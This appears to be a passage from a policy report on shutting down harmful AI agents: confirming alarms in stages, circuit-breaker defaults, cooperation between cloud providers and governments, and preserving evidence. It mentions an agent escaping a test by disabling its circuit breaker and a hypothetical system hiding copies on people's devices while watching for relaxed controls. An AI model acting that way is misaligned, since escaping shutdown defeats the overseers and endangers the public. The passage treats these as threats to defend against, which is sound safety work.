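Automatic defences also make mistakes, which is a good reason to act in stages. Suppose a company receives 100 alarms, of which 20 are real. At each alarm it pauses the agent and runs a separate ten-minute check, which confirms 90 per cent of the real incidents and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false alarms. The check therefore confirms 18 real incidents and eight false alarms, so a confirmed alarm has a 69 per cent chance of being real.

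Suppose a measure would cost $500 million if the alarm were false and could still prevent $500 million of harm if it were real. The measure would be justified only if the probability of a real incident were above 50 per cent, and the first alarm would not meet that threshold until it was confirmed. The company would miss two real incidents, so it should keep the agents involved paused until a person has reviewed them. The calculation assumes that the check does not rely on the same logs as the alarm.

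Gruetzemacher recommends that if a circuit breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default. This is sensible for an agent in a test, which could otherwise escape by disabling the circuit breaker. It is more dangerous for a hospital network, where an attacker could cause a shutdown by disabling the circuit breaker. Hospitals need a default that cuts off the agent but keeps the rest of the network running.

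Agents may also be spread across several cloud providers or countries, as the government's reply to Clement-Jones implied. In that case, no single provider can see every copy, and a national order has no force abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that some in the industry also wanted British firms to rely less on foreign technology. That would take years and still leave Britain exposed to agents running abroad.

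Providers could agree much sooner to honour one another's urgent requests temporarily. For example, a duty engineer at one cloud company might ask another company to pause a named account for an hour while both check the evidence. The agreement would have to specify how they verify the caller, who pays for a mistake and what happens when the hour ends. A short pause is easier to accept than a foreign order to delete a customer's work, and it would give governments time to debate more drastic action.

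Governments may get a chance to agree on similar arrangements in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which aims partly to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Countries could accept that aim without agreeing whom to call or what that person may switch off. Those details will be harder to negotiate, especially between governments that suspect each other of using AI agents for spying.

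Finally, a hurried shutdown could destroy the evidence needed to understand the incident. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, and deleting an agent may remove the only record of where it sent copies. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical system that hides parts of itself on ordinary people's devices, including a small program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities have relaxed their controls. Investigators would need the original system's records to find these hidden parts.

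Responders can avoid much of the conflict between stopping an agent and preserving evidence by acting in the right order. If an agent is causing harm, they can cut its network connection while leaving the machine on, then copy its memory and logs before deleting anything. They should keep the copies on equipment with no outside connection, because a working copy of a dangerous agent is also dangerous. Copying may take hours, but the agent can't reach anyone else's systems during that time.
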